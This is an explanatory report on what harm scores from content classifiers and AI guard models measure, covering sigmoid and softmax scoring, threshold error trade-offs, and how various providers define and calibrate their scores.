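# What harm scores from content classifiers measure, and whether their thresholds transfer

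## What is a harm score, and what does a threshold do with it?

A content classifier is a program that takes text or an image and returns a number for each of several kinds of harm, usually including hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules. AI developers use them to screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Some providers call the number a confidence, others a probability or a severity. This report uses *harm score* for all of these.

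Most users of a classifier act only when the score reaches a *threshold*, at or above which their system flags the content, blocks it or sends it for review. Whether a threshold of 0.8 sets a standard for how much harm a platform will tolerate depends on what a score of 0.8 means, and on whether it will mean the same thing next year, in another language or with another company's classifier.

### From text to score

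Suppose someone comments on a local news story: "You are a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you." The platform's software sends the comment to a classifier, which may run on the platform's own machines or be an online service sold by another company.

The classifier turns the text into a list of numbers, its *features*. In older systems, engineers picked the features by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a film-review classifier with six features, including a count of approving words and a count of disapproving ones. Each feature has a weight (2.5 for every approving word, −5.0 for every disapproving one), and in a real system the weights come from training on examples that people have labelled. Modern classifiers work out their own features inside a neural network, but the last step is much the same. The program multiplies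 each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is one raw value, the *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative.

Say the raw value for the insult is 1.4. To bring it into the range from 0 to 1, the classifier applies the *sigmoid* function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With z = 1.4, e^(−1.4) is about 0.25, so the score is 1 divided by 1.25, or 0.80. A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and negative values give less. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so raising the raw value from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the score only from 0.982 to 0.993.

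One reason to use the sigmoid is that it converts log odds exactly into a probability. If the raw value of 1.4 is the logarithm of the odds that the comment is harmful, those odds are about four to one, which is a probability of 0.80. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, anyone who applies the sigmoid is implicitly interpreting the raw value as log odds. The formula returns 0.80 for 1.4 whether or not four in five such comments are harmful.

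When exactly one of several labels can be right, as with "safe" and "unsafe", classifiers use the *softmax*, a function related to the sigmoid. It raises e to the power of each label's raw value and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the scores add up to 1. Harm categories can overlap, since a comment can be both hateful and violent, so a classifier typically applies a separate sigmoid to each category instead of a softmax.

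The two-label softmax matters because many *guard models* use it. A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to judge whether prompts or responses are harmful. Like any language model, it computes a logit for every word (strictly, every token) that could come next. In the procedure of *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), the software picks out the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", discards the rest and computes

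p(unsafe) = e^(ℓ_U) / (e^(ℓ_U) + e^(ℓ_S))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(ℓ_U) shows that this is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so logits of 12.4 and 11.0 give 0.80 again. The score doesn't reflect how much probability the model gave to the two labels together, which could be nearly all of it or only a twentieth.

Developers can also adjust the formula. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a guard model for images, divides the log likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" by a temperature before comparing them, and adds a second constant to allow for uncertainty. With that constant at zero, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.67 without changing how the images rank. Some guard models skip this calculation. The one in *FlexGuard* (2026) is instructed to write a numeric risk score according to a set of rules, so the score is part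 of the generated text.

### From score to action

Whoever deployed the classifier decides what happens to the insult that scored 0.80. Meta (2022) describes a common arrangement in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

The simplest rule has one threshold and one action. The platform deletes the insult if the threshold is 0.80 but leaves it up if the threshold is 0.85. Many systems have two thresholds, with a separate action for scores between them. The vendor Moderation API, for example, by default allows content below 0.5, rejects it above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person, who would review this comment. A system can also use a number other than the harm score to choose cases for review. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla-language chatbots,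 refuses a prompt when its "unsafe" score is at least 0.43. It sends a remaining prompt for review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and it allows everything else. Its developers chose these values on a set of development prompts to balance catching unsafe prompts against stopping safe ones, and they keep a lower threshold of 0.35 for anyone who wants to catch more unsafe prompts.

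*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible actions: deleting content, putting it behind an age barrier, blocking it by country, adding a warning label and keeping it out of recommendations. The paper notes that sites with few resources may rely on the threshold alone, although Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used toxicity classifier Perspective API, discourages this.

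### Counting the errors

Any threshold will produce mistakes unless every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one. The ten invented comments below show how people count these mistakes. The last column gives the verdict of careful human reviewers, which we assume for now is correct.

| Comment | Raw value | Harm score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People like you should be beaten in the street." | 3.0 | 0.95 | yes |
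| "I'll kill you if you eat the last slice, lol" | 2.0 | 0.88 | no |
| "You are a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you." | 1.4 | 0.80 | yes |
| "Go back to where you came from." | 0.8 | 0.69 | yes |
| "Damn, that final was brutal. Loved it." | 0.4 | 0.60 | no |
| "He called my son a parasite and nobody objected." | 0.2 | 0.55 | no |
| "Some families just lower the tone of a street." | −0.6 | 0.35 | yes |
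| "This council is useless." | −1.2 | 0.23 | no |
| "Does the bus still stop here on Sundays?" | −3.0 | 0.05 | no |
| "Lovely photos, thank you." | −4.0 | 0.02 | no |

Four of the ten comments are harmful, so the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful, is 40%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the system flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items that it misses. Hartmann and colleagues call false positives over-moderation and false negatives under-moderation. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It matters to a reviewer with a full queue because it measures how much of the queue is worth looking at.

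| Threshold | Comments flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 50% | 0% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 17% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Raising the threshold never increases the false positive rate and never reduces the false negative rate. At 0.30 the system catches the coded remark about families but also flags the joke about pizza, the football fan and the parent reporting abuse. At 0.90 it flags no harmless comments but misses three out of four harmful ones. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold goes up. It drops when the threshold moves from 0.65 to 0.80, because the system then misses another harmful comment but still flags the same harmless ones.

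There is no special reason to use 0.5 as the threshold, though textbooks often start there. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of its machine learning course, advises against it when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is rare. Harmful content is usually rare. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) analysed 1.25 million news comments, of which crowd raters judged 7.6% toxic. If the invented classifier kept its error rates at the 0.65 threshold on a thousand comments with that base rate, it would flag 57 of the 76 harmful comments and 154 of the 924 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 75% to 27% with no change to the classifier or the threshold.

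Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also misleading when harmful comments are rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would be correct on 92.4% of those thousand comments but would catch none of the harmful ones.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a classifier ranks items, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The ten comments make 24 such pairs, and the harmful comment scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or 0.79. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. Since only the order counts, the raw values in the second column give the same AUC as the scores in the third. Halving every score also leaves the AUC at 0.79, but the highest score is then below 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. An excellent AUC in a vendor's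 report therefore doesn't show a customer where to set the threshold.

### Three readings of 0.8

On the first reading, a score of 0.8 is a probability. The comment is 80% likely to be harmful, and about 800 of every thousand comments with that score are harmful. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic tweets, uses a version of this reading, taking a toxicity score of 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the content toxic. The share of people who object is not quite the same as the chance of being harmful, but both are frequencies that someone could count. This reading is very useful if it holds, because it lets a platform derive its threshold from its values. If deleting a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up, deletion makes sense when p, the probability that the comment is harmful, is greater than 4 × (1 − p), which means p is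 above 0.8.

On the second reading, 0.8 measures *severity*, or how bad the content is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible). Moderation API describes its score in similar terms, as a summary of how problematic the content is. A platform that accepts this reading can base penalties on the score, such as a warning at 0.6 and a ban at 0.9.

A comment can be very likely to count as harmful without being severe, and likelihood and severity can rank the same comments differently. "You're an idiot" is almost certainly an insult, but a petty one. "I know which school your daughter goes to" may be a neighbour's small talk or a threat against a child. A probability score should rank the first comment higher, but a severity score might well rank the second higher if it grades content by the worst thing it could mean. When Meta decides which posts its reviewers should see first, it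 treats severity and the likelihood of a violation as separate factors, alongside how fast a post is spreading. Yet it explains severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, which shows how easily the two ideas are confused.

The last reading is the weakest: a comment scoring 0.8 ranks above those scoring 0.7 and below those scoring 0.9. On this reading, the scores justify sorting a queue and starting from the top, but little else. A threshold of 0.8 splits the ranked list, but the number alone doesn't show how many comments above it are harmless or how bad the ones below it are.

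Developers run into this ambiguity when they choose thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone whose image had been flagged with a violence score of 0.35 asked how to set their own thresholds, and whether a sexual score of 50% and above would mean "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt?" That question has an answer if the score measures severity, but not if it measures the probability that an image breaks the rule, because either picture could score 0.5 when the classification is uncertain.

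### Who relies on the number

Platforms are the largest users of harm scores. Automated classifiers now determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to human review, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a further shift towards AI-first enforcement, with people still making the most complex and consequential decisions. A platform that mistakes likelihood for severity will set its harshest penalties at the highest scores. It will then suspend people for unmistakable but trivial insults and leave up veiled threats because they score lower.

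AI developers can score both a user's prompt and the model's answer. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers request both scores together, and tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic blocking decision. A developer who blocks at 0.8 and treats the score as a probability will expect at most one block in five to be a mistake. If the score is only a ranking, the true share of mistakes could be one in fifty or one in two. At one in two, half the blocks would be mistakes, affecting users such as nurses asking about overdoses and novelists writing a murder.

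Researchers often use harm scores as data. According to Yue and Vance, most of what is known about toxicity in online conversations came from automatic labelers, usually Perspective API, which shuts down at the end of 2026, and the next measurements will come from large language models. Some studies count the comments that score above a threshold, so their totals depend on what that threshold means. Others average the scores. Calling a forum that averages 0.4 twice as toxic as one that averages 0.2 is meaningless if the scores only rank comments. If the scores are probabilities, it means that the forum has twice the share of harmful comments, regardless of how vicious they are.

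## What do providers say their scores mean?

Each of the three readings has some support in providers' documentation. Jigsaw defined Perspective API's score as a likelihood, and Microsoft grades content by severity. OpenAI used to describe its score as a confidence but told developers not to treat it as a probability, so it could be read as little more than a ranking. Google returns both a likelihood and a severity for the same content, while Amazon uses one or the other depending on the product.

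### The likelihood of what?

Jigsaw's documentation for developers described a Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as having some attribute, such as toxicity. In its example, "You are an idiot" scores 0.8 because eight out of ten people would see it as toxic. A survey of readers could test this claim without settling whether the comment really is toxic.

Small changes in wording alter what a provider claims its score means. Perspective's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, described the score as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic. "Someone" could mean a randomly chosen reader or at least one member of an audience. If one reader in ten objects to a comment, a randomly chosen reader has a 10% chance of objecting, but the chance that at least one of twenty readers objects is 88% (1 − 0.9^20, if they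 judge independently). The second number grows with the audience, so it can't be a fixed property of the text. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, presumably meant the first. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the models as scoring the "perceived impact" of a phrase on a conversation, which sounds more like a measure of damage. Jigsaw also defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, so the score is the likelihood that a reader will think the comment is likely to have that effect.

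Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the people who labelled Perspective's training examples used a looser rule, under which a comment counted as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make someone leave. They also deny that the scores are calibrated. By their account, Jigsaw's 2017 technical documentation describes scores normalised against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Few comment sections are half toxic, and a score that was correct for that dataset would be too high wherever toxic comments are rarer. But Jigsaw has retrained the model since 2017, so the documentation is better evidence of how Jigsaw first built the scale than of what a score means in 2026.

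Perspective also has an attribute called Severe Toxicity. By Jigsaw's general definition, a score of 0.3 on it would mean that three in ten readers find the comment severely toxic. It is easy to mistake the attribute for a severity scale and read that score as meaning the comment is mild. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not offer direct migration support when Perspective closes, so customers will have to work out for themselves what their old thresholds correspond to on other services.

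OpenAI's wording has changed more sharply. In *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, Jimstacy2 (2024) asked on a Microsoft forum how OpenAI's scores corresponded to Microsoft's levels. A Microsoft employee repeated OpenAI's description at the time, which was that a score was the model's confidence that the input violated OpenAI's policy and that developers should not interpret it as a probability. The employee said that no direct mapping existed but suggested a rough one, in which scores from 0.3 to 0.7 became medium severity. This mapping treats confidence as a degree of harm, which neither company's definition supports.

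Four months later OpenAI released a new model and said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies, and would be significantly more consistent across future models. A developer could now expect about four in five items scoring 0.8 to be violations, which the earlier wording had ruled out.

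As of November 2026, OpenAI again defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and it no longer says whether the score is a probability. It also says that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. This warning seems to conflict with the promise of consistency, although they could both be true if the changes are small. Nobody could have tested the promise by June 2026, because the September 2024 model was still current.

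The new definition also makes the score a measure of the model's confidence that a kind of content is present, rather than that a policy has been violated. OpenAI's violence category covers anything that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and the example in its guide is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. That score reflects the model's confidence that the frame depicts violence, but it doesn't show that the frame is harmful or even gory, since graphic violence has its own category.

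A score of 0 from OpenAI's classifier can be a missing measurement, though it looks just like a very low score. Several categories, including hate and harassment, accept only text, and the model returns 0 for them when a developer sends an image alone. A racist cartoon and a photograph of a teapot would both score 0 for hate.

OpenAI's published evidence doesn't settle whether the scores are probabilities. The 2024 announcement includes a chart of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against the share of harmful items caught as the threshold is lowered. The area, like AUC, depends only on how the classifier ranks the test items. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures show that the model ranks sexual content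 well. Neither document shows how often items with a given score turn out to be violations, which OpenAI would need to show to support the claim of calibration.

### Providers that use both meanings

Google distinguishes likelihood from severity most clearly. Its *Safety and content filters*, a guide for businesses that use Gemini models through Google Cloud, describes two scores for every harm category. The probability score reflects how likely a response is to be associated with the harm, and the severity score reflects the magnitude of the harm. Google sorts each score into four levels, from negligible to high, and notes that content can be high on one and low on the other. *Safety settings*, which covers the Gemini API, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe.

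Google's sample outputs show how the levels relate to the numbers. One blocked response has a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content. A severity of 0.28 is low in one sample and 0.31 is medium in another, so the levels are not equal quarters of the range. Medium seems to begin well below the middle, provided Google uses the same cut-offs for every category and model. Google describes both scores as rounded to one decimal place, although the samples show many more. With that rounding, 0.28 and 0.31 would both become 0.3, despite their different levels.

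Only some of Google's controls use severity. The Gemini API and the Google Cloud console block on probability alone. Developers who call the models through Google Cloud can choose a blocking method named "severity", which blocks a response when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level. At any given level, this method blocks everything the probability method would, and possibly more. It therefore can't allow obvious but petty insults while stopping severe threats. A developer who wants that would have to turn off automatic blocking and write their own rule, but not every customer can turn off blocking and still receive the scores.

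It isn't clear which method applies by default. Google's guide lists severity as the default, but *SafetySetting*, part of the reference documentation that Google no longer updates, lists probability.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, scores confidence in one product and severity in another. Its Bedrock service lets customers run AI models with filters called guardrails. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that the standard filters grade content by confidence, from none to high, and that a statement classified as hate with high confidence is very likely to be hateful. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface, added on 16 June 2026, that returns numbers. For hate, violence, sexual content, insults and misconduct, the number is a severity score.

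This severity score has only six possible values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. AWS stresses in *Score definitions* that the score describes the content, not the model's certainty. A separate filter for personal data returns a confidence score instead. That makes sense because an email address is either in the text or not, and the model can only be more or less sure it has found one. The confidence score uses the same six values, so a single response can contain a 0.8 for severity and a 0.8 for confidence.

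AWS, however, uses "severity" to mean how strongly content matches a category's criteria, with 1.0 as the closest match. A petty insult can therefore score higher than a dangerous but veiled threat, because the insult fits its category's definition almost perfectly and the threat fits the definition of violence only loosely. Strength of match is arguably closer to likelihood than to severity, because the better an example fits a category, the surer most judges will be that it belongs there.

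The examples in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* add to the confusion about what its scores mean. "How can I use a knife for a murder?" scores 1.0 for violence, which is consistent with either reading. A request for help with hacking a bank scores 0.6 for violence, although it involves no physical force. AWS suggests that developers block "high-confidence threats" and send ambiguous findings to human reviewers. To do this, its sample code blocks severity scores of 0.8 and above and escalates those from 0.4 up to 0.8. But a moderately violent text can be unambiguous, such as a plain description of one man shoving another. These examples are illustrations, not test results, but they show AWS using the severity score as if it measured confidence.

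The fixed steps also mean that some threshold changes have no effect. The sample code acts on personal data when confidence is at least 0.7, which has the same effect as a threshold of 0.8. Moving the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 would not change the results either.

Guard models with graded labels can mix the meanings too. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which people may disagree. It therefore indicates disagreement, though a reader would expect it to mean moderate harm. Hartmann and colleagues note that the prompt for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma includes the definition of harm, so whoever writes the prompt decides what the score measures.

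### Microsoft's severity rubric

Microsoft defines severity for its customers in much more detail than Google or AWS do. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, it describes four levels (safe, low, medium and high) and gives examples of each for text and images. It also numbers severity from 0 to 7. A neural network assigns the level, but customers don't see any measure of its confidence, so they can't tell a clear "medium" from one that was nearly "low".

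If the levels measured severity alone, content at the same level would be about equally bad, and content at a higher level would be worse. These pairs of entries show that the rubric often doesn't follow this pattern.

| Category and level | One entry | Another entry at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, low (text) | Positive portrayal or protection of identity groups | Stereotypes and prejudiced views |
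| Violence, medium (text) | References to genocide without endorsement | Instructions for a violent act |
| Violence, high (text) | References to forced labour | Plans to attack people with explosives |
| Self-harm, low (text) | Seeking professional help | Instructions for drastic, unhealthy weight loss |
| Sexual, high (images) | Sex in artwork | Child sexual exploitation |

Microsoft's low level for hate includes content about identity groups, whether it attacks or defends them. The image examples for that level include the "No Hate Speech" movement and a disabled candidate whom an employer has passed over for a job. A slur quoted in a dictionary also belongs there. If the classifier followed the rubric, a platform that set its threshold at low to catch stereotyping would also flag campaigns against stereotyping.

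Elsewhere the level depends on context, intent or explicitness. A violent scene in a novel is low if the author doesn't glorify it, but a neutral reference to a real mass shooting is medium. Microsoft's example of medium violence is advice on shooting a stranger without getting caught, so by these definitions a historian's mention of the Holocaust is at the same level as instructions for murder. The definitions also list history among the contexts that make content safe, so a sentence from a history textbook could be either safe or medium. The example of low-level hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid", although the description of the medium level includes insults to individuals.

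The right severity level for a self-harm message may depend on how the score is used. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone whose friend has died by suicide, who is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A low grade is sensible for deciding what to block, but for a charity deciding which messages to answer first, that message might be the most urgent in the queue.

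Each level of the rubric groups different kinds of content together, which may suit some customers. A children's website, for example, may well want to screen out every mention of genocide, however scholarly. But customers who want to allow only some of the content at a given level can't do so by moving the threshold. Microsoft filters at medium by default, which under the rubric would remove neutral references to genocide from a history museum's chatbot. Raising the threshold to high would allow those references, but it would also allow instructions for violence. Microsoft tells customers with educational, medical or creative content to consider a custom policy.

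Microsoft has also reversed the descriptions of its thresholds. As of June 2026, its table of settings called the low threshold the "least restrictive" and the high threshold the "most restrictive", but the low setting flags content at the low, medium and high levels, while the high setting flags only high-level content. Microsoft's Windows documentation correctly says that the low setting further reduces the risk and returns only content at levels 0 and 1. A customer who trusted the table and wanted a stricter filter than the default would switch from medium to high, and would let through everything that Microsoft grades as medium. Mistakes are more likely because AWS uses the words in the opposite way. Its "low" filter strength is the loosest of its active settings and blocks only high-confidence content.

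### Published evidence for the definitions

A provider can publish a precise definition of its scores without showing that the scores fit it. It could support a claim that they are probabilities by comparing them with how often the content was harmful, or a claim that they measure severity by comparing them with independent judgements of how bad the content was. The amount of public criticism is a poor guide to which provider does best. Hartmann and colleagues observe that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own bias evaluations, and that its closed competitors offer no comparable record.

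| Provider and score | Stated meaning | Range and steps | Evidence for that meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | Likelihood that a reader perceives the text as toxic | 0 to 1, continuous | Model cards exist, but Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated |
| OpenAI, category scores | Confidence that content is in the category; announced in 2024 as a calibrated probability | 0 to 1, continuous | AUPRC, which tests ranking; no calibration figures in the 2024 announcement or the 2026 developer information |
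| Google, probability | Likelihood that a response is associated with the harm | 0 to 1, also four levels | None in the filter guide |
| Google, severity | Magnitude of the harm | 0 to 1, also four levels | None in the filter guide |
| AWS, standard filters | Confidence that content is harmful | Four levels | None in the configuration guide |
| AWS, guardrail checks | Severity, defined as strength of match | 0 to 1 in six steps | None in the score definitions |
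| AWS, personal data | Certainty that the data is present | 0 to 1 in six steps | None in the score definitions |
| Microsoft, harm categories | Severity according to a written rubric | Four levels, also numbered 0 to 7 | Examples for each level; no test results in the rubric |

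## What does training make the score estimate?

The way a provider trains a classifier limits what its scores can mean, however the provider describes them. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs fit the labels people gave to example texts. If the only labels are yes and no, the score estimates the probability that people would label a text yes.

### From yes/no labels to a probability

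Developers usually train on such labels with the *cross-entropy loss*, a formula for how badly a score fits a label. If y is 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", and s is the score, the loss on one label is

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

For a "toxic" label, a score of 0.95 costs 0.05 and a score of 0.05 costs 3.00. Now suppose that a fraction q of the labels for some text are "toxic". The average loss is −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], and its slope as s changes is

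(s − q) / (s(1 − s))

The average loss falls as s rises toward q and increases once s passes q, so it is lowest at s = q. If 95 of 100 readers say "toxic", the average loss is 0.199 at a score of 0.95, but 0.240 at 0.99 and 0.292 at 0.80. The score that minimizes the loss is the average of the 0 and 1 labels, which statisticians call the *expected label*.

A loss with this property is called *proper*. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give squared error as another example, so switching between the two would not change what the score estimates. The source of the labels does:

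- If each label comes from one reader, the expected label is the share of readers who would say yes. Training on the share itself has the same effect. Civil Comments, a public set of 1.8 million comments, records these shares, as Yadav (2026) explains in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*.
- If each label is the majority vote of a panel, the expected label is the chance that most of the panel would say yes.
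- If reviewers label texts under a written policy, it is the chance that a reviewer would find a violation.

A real classifier only approximates the expected label, because it uses one set of weights for all texts and scores a new comment by its resemblance to the comments it was trained on. Błasiok and colleagues give an example where a simple model fails. Each item has a single feature, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 3 for the other. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A sigmoid curve can't follow those steps, so even the best-fitting one gives wrong probabilities.

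Large neural networks are more flexible. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a simple adjustment to a network's scores would reduce the loss, good training has probably already made it. But this only helps if reducing the loss on the training examples also reduces it on new text.

### An insult and a veiled threat

Suppose 100 readers see two comments. Ninety-five of them call the first, "Shut up, you stupid cow", toxic but mild. The second, "Your back door doesn't lock properly, does it?", appears under a post by a woman who lives alone. Sixty readers find it toxic and frightening, while the other forty take it for neighbourly advice.

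| | Insult | Veiled threat |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who call it toxic | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| How bad those readers think it is | Mild | Grave |
| Ideal score, trained on individual labels | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Ideal score, trained on majority votes of five readers | 0.999 | 0.68 |

Suppose 95 of 100 readers label an insult toxic, while only 60 recognise a threat and label it toxic. All 60 think the threat is worse, but the insult scores higher. Both scores are correct, because 0.95 and 0.60 are exactly the shares of readers who object. Each "toxic" label enters the loss as a 1 whether the reader was irritated or terrified, so the threat's score would stay the same if those 60 readers came to think it twice as bad.

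The last row assumes that the developer draws five readers at random for each label. Majority voting pushes scores away from 0.5, so a comment that 30% of readers object to would score only 0.16. A threshold of 0.65 would flag the threat if the developer had trained on majority votes, but not if they had trained on individual labels. If the labels came from reviewers enforcing a ban on explicit threats, the threat might score close to 0, however many readers it frightened.

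Likelihood is easily mistaken for severity. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025), a study of moderation by language models, describes toxicity scores from Perspective and OpenAI as the perceived likelihood of harmful language, but then uses them to sort its test items by severity. That method would rank the threat as less severe than the insult.

A GitHub user asked whether scores from the company Unitary's toxicity classifiers were probabilities or "the extent of the toxicity", and was told they were probabilities. That fits Yue and Vance's description of how Unitary's Detoxify models were trained, with a toxicity output passed through a sigmoid. One version was trained on Civil Comments. If Unitary trained it on the raw shares of raters who objected to each comment, its score estimates that share; otherwise, it estimates the chance that a majority would object.

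### Classifiers trained on grades

To measure severity, a developer can ask raters to grade each item, for example as mild, moderate or severe. The simplest classifier treats the grades as separate categories and uses a softmax to give each one a probability. *Ordinal regression* also uses the order of the grades. In one common form, the model estimates the probability that an item is worse than mild and the probability that it is worse than moderate. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the estimated probabilities are 0.3 for mild, 0.5 for moderate and 0.2 for severe.

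The 0.2 for "severe" is still the likelihood that a rater would choose the top grade. Perspective's Severe Toxicity score is also a likelihood. To get a single number for severity, the developer has to assign values to the grades and average them, weighted by their likelihoods. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the item above averages 1.9. An item with a 55% chance of being mild and a 45% chance of being severe also averages 1.9, though a moderator might want to handle it quite differently.

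Using the order of the severity grades doesn't necessarily make a model better at grading. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested severity classifiers on 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each graded by five crowd workers. They used macro-F1, a measure of correct grading that counts every grade equally and has a maximum of 1. A plain softmax model scored 0.682, while four models that used the order of the grades scored between 0.587 and 0.674.

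A guard model can learn both to label an AI model's response safe or unsafe and, separately, to grade it from 0 (safe) to 4, as Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) showed in *BingoGuard*. For privacy invasion, level 1 is general discussion and level 4 is instructions that someone could act on. Their guard model's macro-F1 for grading was 0.784, against 0.543 for OpenAI's GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. GPT-4o had no training on these grades, so the comparison mainly shows the value of such training.

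### What the "unsafe" score of a guard model estimates

When a guard model's score comes from the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", its meaning still depends on the training labels. Developers train the guard to write the correct label after each example, using cross-entropy loss over its whole vocabulary. If the labels are verdicts under a policy, the score estimates the probability of an "unsafe" verdict under that policy. If a general-purpose model has had no training on moderation labels, its score is only the probability that the next token is "unsafe" rather than "safe", and doesn't estimate the judgments of any particular group of raters or reviewers.

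These scores tend to bunch at the extremes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that three of the guards they examined, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, made most of their predictions on one set of prompts with 90% to 100% confidence. Extreme scores can be accurate, since reviewers who apply a clear policy should give predictable verdicts. But Liu and colleagues found that the guards were too confident, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how well such confidence matches accuracy. Even accurate scores would leave little room to separate bad content from terrible content if they were packed between 0.9 and 1.

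A guard trained on policy verdicts may be poor at predicting what ordinary readers find toxic. Yadav tested five guards on 435 items from Civil Comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had said so. The guards' AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for Perspective and 0.97 for the version of Detoxify trained on Civil Comments. Yadav suggests that developers tune guards to catch clear violations rather than to rank borderline comments. That is plausible, but Perspective and Detoxify also had an unfair advantage because both had trained on this dataset.

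### Whose judgement the score predicts

When readers disagree about a comment, its score depends on who labeled the training data. Suppose 90% of women and 40% of men call a comment toxic. Labels from equal numbers of men and women lead to a score of 0.65, while labels from a panel that is four-fifths men lead to 0.50. Each score is correct for its own panel, but a threshold of 0.6 flags the comment only when the panel is evenly split.

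Raters often disagree about severity. In the Instagram data, all five raters chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments, although their instructions included an example of each grade. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.19 across the three grades. The annotators in *BingoGuard* reached 0.67, but they were grading responses that Yin and colleagues had generated to fit each level.

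Yadav points out that when half the raters call a comment toxic, the 0.5 reflects a split over values, not a 50% chance that removing it would be objectively wrong. Careless raters, or a joke that half of them missed, could also produce a 0.5.

Majority labels hide how raters split. Bisharat and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on majority grades and once on the share of raters who chose each grade. The two versions picked the majority grade almost equally well, with macro-F1 of 0.685 and 0.696. But the majority-trained version misplaced about 32% of its probability relative to the raters' actual split, compared with 23% for the other version. Adjusting the majority-trained version's outputs after training also reduced this to 23%, so most of the difference came from how extreme its probabilities were.

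A model that predicts the overall split perfectly still doesn't show who objects. Bisharat and colleagues studied this with an irony dataset that recorded the raters' gender. Men called 32% of the items ironic and women 30%, yet the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of the items. Training on shares slightly improved the fit to both men's and women's labels but did not narrow the gap between them. Irony is low-stakes, and the gap might be larger or smaller for threats or slurs.

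Some researchers therefore model raters separately. One approach predicts each rater's own label. Another, called *jury learning*, lets the platform choose the mix of people whose verdicts to predict. A platform for survivors of domestic abuse could give more weight to people likely to recognise the comment about the back door as a threat. A developer can average the separate predictions to estimate the overall share, but can't use the share alone to determine how each person would label the comment.

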